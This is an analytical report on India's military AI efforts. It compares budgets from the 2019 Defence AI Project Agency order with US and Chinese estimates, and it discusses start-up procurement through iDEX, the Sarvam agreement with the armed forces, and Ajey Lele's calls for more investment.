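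The parliamentary committee got slightly more detail when it asked how the ministry makes sure that AI systems learn from officers with field experience. The ministry replied that the agency brings the service headquarters and state-owned firms together to find uses for AI and start projects, and that it deals with data sharing and infrastructure. This describes the agency's job, not what it has achieved. More practically, the ministry said that officers can help create and label training data, and that a joint group of DRDO and the armed forces will draw on their experience.

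Asif's main criticism is that DRDO, private companies and research institutions collaborate poorly, and that India hasn't brought its technology firms and start-ups fully into defence research. Asif wants a permanent mechanism linking DRDO to the military, so that designers build what the forces need, and a central innovation council to oversee research, production and deployment. The council proposal is a little odd, because India already has a Defence AI Council and the article mentions neither it nor the agency. The omission may be a sign that the two bodies have done little to make themselves known.

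The committee put part of this charge to the ministry, in nearly the same words as Asif's article. The complaint was that dependence on foreign technology was delaying an Indian defence AI industry. The ministry didn't dispute this, and admitted a "definite gap" in the data needed to train reliable systems and a dependence on imported AI chips. It also said that a full process for bringing military experts, data scientists and engineers together "needs to be institutionalized and established", and that this would require changes to the government's financial rules.

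The ministry has several separate AI efforts, but it acknowledges in its own answer that the process meant to join them up doesn't exist yet. The young scientist laboratory for AI works with all three services, DRDO has research centres at the Indian Institutes of Technology, and several schemes fund start-ups and universities. The ministry also released its framework for trustworthy AI in 2024.

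The ministry says India still needs a classified system for storing defence data and supplying computing power, common standards for testing AI, and national ranges where the forces can try out autonomous machines. The task force had recommended much the same foundations seven years earlier, in 2018, and the agency has been responsible for setting standards since 2019.

The ministry also says that safety, ethics and accountability for AI in combat still need strengthening. ThePrint complains that the committee's report names no oversight body. That is slightly harsh, since the ministry's replies mention the council and the agency, but they don't describe either as overseeing AI weapons. The ministry promised human oversight of critical operations and monitoring of systems after deployment, but didn't say who would check either.

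In his October 2025 article, Lele calls for more investment but doesn't judge how well DRDO, the council or the agency have used the money they already had.

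## How far behind the United States and China is India, and what does Lele propose?

India is far behind the United States and China in computing power, and almost certainly in military AI spending, though the spending figures are too rough to give a reliable ratio. Lele proposes that India invest more and build the technology at home. His October 2025 article doesn't say how much India should spend, on what, or by when.

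### Lele's proposal

Lele ends that article by saying India must "continue to invest robustly" in algorithmic warfare, develop its own capabilities, support research and keep innovation in step with changes in war. The word "continue" suggests he thinks India is already on the right course. But he gives no sum, timetable or order of priority, so it's hard to tell whether he wants spending to rise by 10% or tenfold.

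Lele reports that the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said scientists, soldiers and industry must stop thinking like imitators and that India must become a creator and standard-setter. Lele also wants home-grown technology, but he uses milder language and doesn't call Indians imitators himself.

He doesn't compare India with the United States or China there either. He mentions the major powers only to say that they are reluctant to accept binding rules on military AI. He came a little closer in February 2026, when he wrote about the commercial, not military, power of the big technology companies, which MP-IDSA's *Ajey Lele’s Article ‘AI Impact Summit 2026’* (2026) describes as "mainly controlling the AI business".

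Lele also doesn't explain in 2025 why the technology should be Indian. His later article on Anthropic is about the United States, but it suggests a good reason. An army that relies on someone else's model can lose access to it. The Pentagon had time to replace Claude and could turn to other American companies. An Indian force that had built its intelligence work around a foreign model might not have the time or the alternatives.

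### The money promised in 2019

The only detailed public budget for Indian military AI is in the February 2019 order. India's Ministry of Defence promised the Defence AI Project Agency Rs 100 crore (one billion rupees) a year for five years. It also told each of the three service headquarters to earmark Rs 100 crore a year from its own budget for AI applications over the same period. Together, these commitments came to Rs 400 crore a year, or Rs 2,000 crore over five years. At the early 2019 exchange rate of about 71 rupees to the dollar, that was roughly $56 million a year, or $280 million in total.

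Many accounts mention only the first Rs 100 crore, including the law firm ELP's summary, *Alerts & Updates 13th Feb 2019* (2019), and OpenGov Asia, which gives the figure as $12.6 million a year. Nanda (2026), in *Meeting China’s Militarisation of AI*, also cites one billion rupees a year. The smaller figure is easy to pick out because it has its own clause, headed "Budget", and the Department of Defence Production, whose secretary chairs the agency, presents it as its own contribution. It was also the only money the ministry gave separately. The services had to find their Rs 300 crore in their existing budgets, and could have met part of the target by relabelling software they meant to buy anyway. The ministry therefore ordered more than Rs 100 crore of spending, though probably not all of the Rs 400 crore was new money.

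India was also spending money on military AI outside the order. Indian Defence Industries' *Defence in Parliament* (2019) reported that in early 2019 the ministry told parliament about a Rs 73.9 crore project at DRDO's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics to analyse intercepted signals. That is almost three-quarters of the agency's yearly allotment. The state-owned firms have much larger research budgets. According to the Standing Committee on Defence's *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026), the aircraft maker HAL spends more than Rs 2,500 crore a year on research and development, and BEL spent Rs 1,472 crore in its last full year. These sums cover every technology the firms work on, but HAL still spends more on research in one year than the ministry's order set aside for AI over five years.

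There seems to be no public record of how much of the Rs 2,000 crore the agency and the services spent. The council could adjust the allotments, so they may have risen or fallen before the five years ended in early 2024. It is also unclear what replaced them. Lele's advice is therefore difficult to assess, because nobody outside the government can say what level of investment India would be continuing.

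### Comparing the budgets

The Delhi Policy Group, an Indian think tank, estimated in 2023 that India spent about $50 million a year on AI and that China spent more than 30 times as much, according to the Sherbrooke Record's *Indian military ramps up AI capabilities to keep up with regional powers*. The Indian figure is close to the Rs 400 crore a year that the ministry told people to set aside in its order, which was worth a little under $50 million at 2023 exchange rates. The think tank may have converted that total, in which case its estimate reflects planned rather than actual spending.

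DRAS, an Indian defence website, puts India's military AI spending in the same year at $700 million, 14 times higher. It credits the figure to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, and CNAS, an American think tank. Perhaps the higher estimate includes drones and military networks that contain some AI, while the lower one covers only spending labelled as AI.

The American figures have a similar problem. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in the 2026 financial year, according to *Simmons Sitrep*, a newsletter from the law firm Simmons & Simmons. The request covers aircraft and vessels as well as the software that runs them. The newsletter also lists $9.4 billion for aerial drones and $5.3 billion for naval projects, which add up to more than the total, so the categories must overlap.

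| What the figure covers | Amount per year | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| India: agency and three services, from 2019 | Rs 400 crore (about $56 million) | Money the ministry ordered set aside |
| India: AI, 2023, Delhi Policy Group | About $50 million | Estimate |
| India: military AI, 2023, DRAS | $700 million | Estimate |
| China: AI, 2023, Delhi Policy Group | More than $1.5 billion | Estimate, from "more than 30 times" India's |
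| United States: autonomous systems, 2026 | $13.4 billion | Budget request |

The American request is 268 times India's $50 million, but this compares buying whole fleets of drones with paying for software. China's spending is even harder to measure. Nanda describes its policy of "military-civil fusion", under which the state can draw universities and private companies into military work. A civilian laboratory may help the Chinese army without its costs appearing as military spending.

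Total military spending is a firmer basis for comparison. Nanda quotes SIPRI's estimates for 2025 of $336 billion for China and $92.1 billion for India, a ratio of about 3.6. If China really spends 30 times as much as India on military AI, then India gives AI about an eighth of the share of military spending that China does. The DRAS figure would weaken this conclusion, although a wider definition would presumably raise China's total too.

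Either way, the 2019 sums were tiny compared with India's defence budget. The government has allocated Rs 784,678 crore to defence for 2026–27, according to the Standing Committee on Defence. Rs 400 crore would be about 0.05% of that.

Spending doesn't measure how well an army uses what it has. Joshi (2026), in *AI in Modern Warfare*, reports that Lieutenant General Dinesh Singh Rana told the AI Impact Summit that the Indian army had used predictive AI tools against Chinese troops who tried to overwhelm Indian positions at Yangtse, on the disputed border, in December 2022. Another general credited AI tools with improving surveillance and targeting during Operation Sindoor. Both were speaking for their own service and Joshi gives no independent evidence, but an army that is far behind China overall can still have AI tools that are useful in a particular place.

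### Is the gap closing?

Reddy (2018), a member of the AI task force, was blunter than Lele has been in his writing on the subject. In *India Should Be Ready To Reap Military Potential Of AI*, published on 1 July 2018, the day after the task force submitted its report, he said that India lagged "significantly behind" both the United States and China. He blamed weak university research, the lack of an Indian Google or Alibaba with money to invest, and weapons-buying rules that were too rigid for AI. He saw India's talent and start-ups as strengths.

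Joshi reached a similar conclusion in February 2026, writing that India had made notable progress in five years but remained clearly behind both countries. By his count, the United States has millions of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation in training and running AI models. China has hundreds of thousands, and India has about 38,000, with another 20,000 on the way.

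Joshi's figure for India seems to cover only one public programme, leaving out chips in private data centres, while his other figures cover entire countries. It matches the "more than 38 thousand" GPUs that the government offers to start-ups and academics through a shared civilian pool, as described in News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission*. India would surely still come third if he counted the private chips. The pool is also a poor measure of the computing power available to the armed forces, since they can't process secret data on machines they share with students. Joshi adds that a small, well-made model can sometimes match a larger one, so the number of chips is only a rough guide to AI capability.

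In Stanford University's 2025 ranking of national AI strength, India came third with a score of 21.59, against 36.95 for China and 78.60 for the United States, according to The Secretariat's *Learning Lessons For India In Battlefield AI*. For research and development alone, India scored 7.13, China 17.22 and the United States 19.15. India looks better on talent. The electronics ministry told the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that India ranks first in the world for the spread of AI skills, but the committee listed a skills shortage among the three main barriers to using AI at scale. Both can be true because a country may have many programmers who use AI but few people who can design a new model or make one work inside a torpedo.

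The other two barriers were computing facilities and datasets, and the committee thought access to data was the worst problem, according to Toppo's (2026) summary in *Impact of Emergence of AI and Related Issues*. But the government's civilian programme, the IndiaAI Mission, allocates 44% of its five-year outlay of Rs 10,372 crore to computing and less than 2% to a platform for sharing datasets. Chips cost more than data platforms, so the shares needn't be equal, but the gap suggests that it is easier to budget for hardware than to get organisations to share their data.

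That is also true of the armed forces. Joshi says that an AI model can't give commanders a complete picture unless it can cross-reference data from all three services, and that the services aren't well enough integrated to allow this. He bases this partly on the air force and navy being hardly visible at the summit, which is weak evidence, but the ministry has also admitted a gap in training data.

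### Lele on the summit and its pledges

Reddy's complaint about big companies is somewhat weaker now. In The Wire's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), Lele lists what businesses promised around the New Delhi meeting. Reliance Industries pledged about $110 billion over seven years for AI and data infrastructure, and the Adani Group pledged $100 billion by 2035 for renewable-powered data centres. Microsoft planned to invest $50 billion across the Global South by 2030 and had already announced $17.5 billion for India.

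The Reliance and Adani pledges total more than twice India's annual military spending. If the companies carry them out, India will have far more computing power than it has now.

Lele was pleased with the event. He thought that the "optics was great", that India had gathered leading figures from around the world, and that governments and companies were ready to cooperate. He also credited India with putting the Global South's views to richer countries. But he wanted a critical look at gains and losses once the euphoria had faded, and after listing the investments, he warned that "only time will tell".

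Lele was right to be cautious, and the partnerships he lists also depend on American companies. The data centre company Yotta will pay over $2 billion for a computing hub that uses chips from the American company Nvidia. Larsen & Toubro, an Indian engineering group, announced a data centre venture with Nvidia, and Tata Consultancy Services signed up the American AI company OpenAI as the first customer for its data centres. These deals would put a lot of computing power in India, but it would run on American chips. They are useful for the economy and may train Indian engineers, but they don't provide the self-reliance that Lele called for four months earlier, and a commercial data centre has no duty to serve the army.

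### Start-ups and the problem of getting an order

The start-up scheme iDEX has grown quickly since 2018. The defence minister said in 2026 that it involved about 676 start-ups and innovators and had signed 548 contracts, according to Angel One's *₹3,853 Crore Defence Prototypes Cleared as iDEX Ecosystem Expands*. The ministry had cleared 58 prototypes, worth Rs 3,853 crore, for purchase and had signed 45 purchase contracts worth Rs 2,326 crore. These figures cover all technologies, not only AI. The 548 figure conflicts with an earlier report in Lokmat Times (2025), which gave 650 development contracts worth around Rs 3,000 crore. Perhaps the higher number included contracts that the ministry had awarded but not yet signed.

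On the minister's figures, there is about one purchase contract for every 12 development contracts. This isn't a success rate, because some of the other products will have failed and many firms must still be working on theirs. But it shows why orders matter so much to a small company. iDEX pays for development in two bands, of Rs 1.5 crore and Rs 25 crore, while the average purchase contract is worth about Rs 52 crore. A start-up can build what the army asked for and then wait for other officials to decide whether to buy it, because iDEX can't place the order itself. "The decisions are not made by IDEX," its representative Vivek Virmani says in Aviation & Defence Universe's *‘iDEX Is a Facilitator, Not a Decision-Maker’*.

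Reddy wrote in 2018 that India needed new ways to acquire AI. CENJOWS, a think tank that works with all three services, still describes complex procurement rules, rigorous tests and long development cycles that "often appear daunting to new entrants" in its *Policy Recommendations Report* (2026). It also defends these procedures as necessary for reliability and value for money. That is reasonable for a missile, but the procedures suit AI less well because a model can be out of date before the trials are over. Parliament's defence committee wants the ministry to write delivery timelines into the procurement procedure, according to Lokmat Times' *Defence procurement procedure should have timeline for delivery*.

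### The Sarvam agreement

The five-year agreement between Sarvam and Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff in October 2026 is the closest India has come to the Indian capability Lele wants. It sets up an "umbrella framework" for projects, according to a company release quoted in Rediff's *India's Defence Gets AI Boost With Sarvam Partnership* (2026). Sarvam will design, build, install and maintain AI applications for operations, training and decision support. The work also includes research and knowledge management, according to Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (2026).

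According to the news agency IANS, the company's separate defence division, Chanakya, will do the work, using models such as Sarvam 105B. The focus areas include finding targets and combining data along the chain from sensor to weapon, with humans overseeing operational decisions. The software is to run on "sovereign infrastructure".

This could ease two of the problems that Joshi and Reddy describe. The services would share one supplier and one set of models, and a young private company would have direct access to military users. But the services could share a model without sharing data, so the navy could still keep its sonar recordings to itself. The announcement gives no price or number of projects, so the agreement may lead to large orders or to a few demonstrations. It also doesn't identify the chipmaker. Since India imports its AI chips, "sovereign" probably means Indian software on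 foreign hardware in Indian buildings.

Sarvam is also an example of how civilian spending can help the armed forces, because the defence ministry can now use technology that another ministry helped to pay for. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) says that Indian generative AI models received over 85% of the more than Rs 1,100 crore in computing subsidies, and names Sarvam among the projects.

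### Would more money help?

Money would solve some of these problems. India could use it to buy GPUs, build a classified data centre and pay people to label thousands of hours of drone video. Over time, India could also use it to train specialists and persuade some of them to stay in the country.

But the government also has to be able to spend the money. It cut the IndiaAI Mission's 2025–26 budget from Rs 2,000 crore to Rs 800 crore. *IT committee flags funding cuts and delays* reports that the electronics ministry had spent only Rs 256 crore by December 2025, and that a parliamentary panel also complained of delays in buying GPUs. For 2026–27, the ministry asked for Rs 2,000 crore and received Rs 1,000 crore.

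The defence ministry does not seem to have the same trouble. During 2025–26, the government raised the military's budget for buying equipment from Rs 148,723 crore to Rs 156,589 crore. For 2026–27, the ministry asked for Rs 184,932 crore and received all of it. According to The Tribune's *Ensure full use of funds*, the defence minister has also approved an extra Rs 500 crore for advanced technology projects at DRDO, which is more than the 2019 order set aside for AI in a year. The ministry could therefore pay for a much bigger AI programme by moving a small part of its existing budget. It apparently hasn't done so, perhaps because it has other priorities or too few projects ready to buy.

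Extra funds would do little to persuade the services to pool data or procurement officials to take risks. Joshi cites the technology adviser Subimal Bhattacharji, who blames slow adoption on the procurement bureaucracy, rivalry between the services and a cautious culture. A larger budget might even worsen the rivalry if each service used its share to build a separate system.

Joshi and Nanda both want India to be selective about the military AI it pursues. Joshi considers it unrealistic to compete with China in every area of AI, and recommends foreign partnerships and capabilities that would deter a stronger opponent. He also says that coming second in military technology is "simply not acceptable", which is hard to reconcile with this. Nanda is more specific, and wants money for border surveillance, cyber defence, electronic warfare, submarine tracking and automated logistics, as well as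 joint test ranges and faster purchasing. He would accept foreign chips from trusted suppliers, and points out that money spent on military AI can't be spent on something else.

Lele's call for investment is compatible with this advice but, unlike Nanda's list, it doesn't help a minister choose between a sonar classifier and a swarm of drones. Nanda's list also fits India's position better than trying to match China's spending. A sensible first step would be to set aside money for purchases as well as research, so that a start-up whose prototype passes its trials can count on an order.
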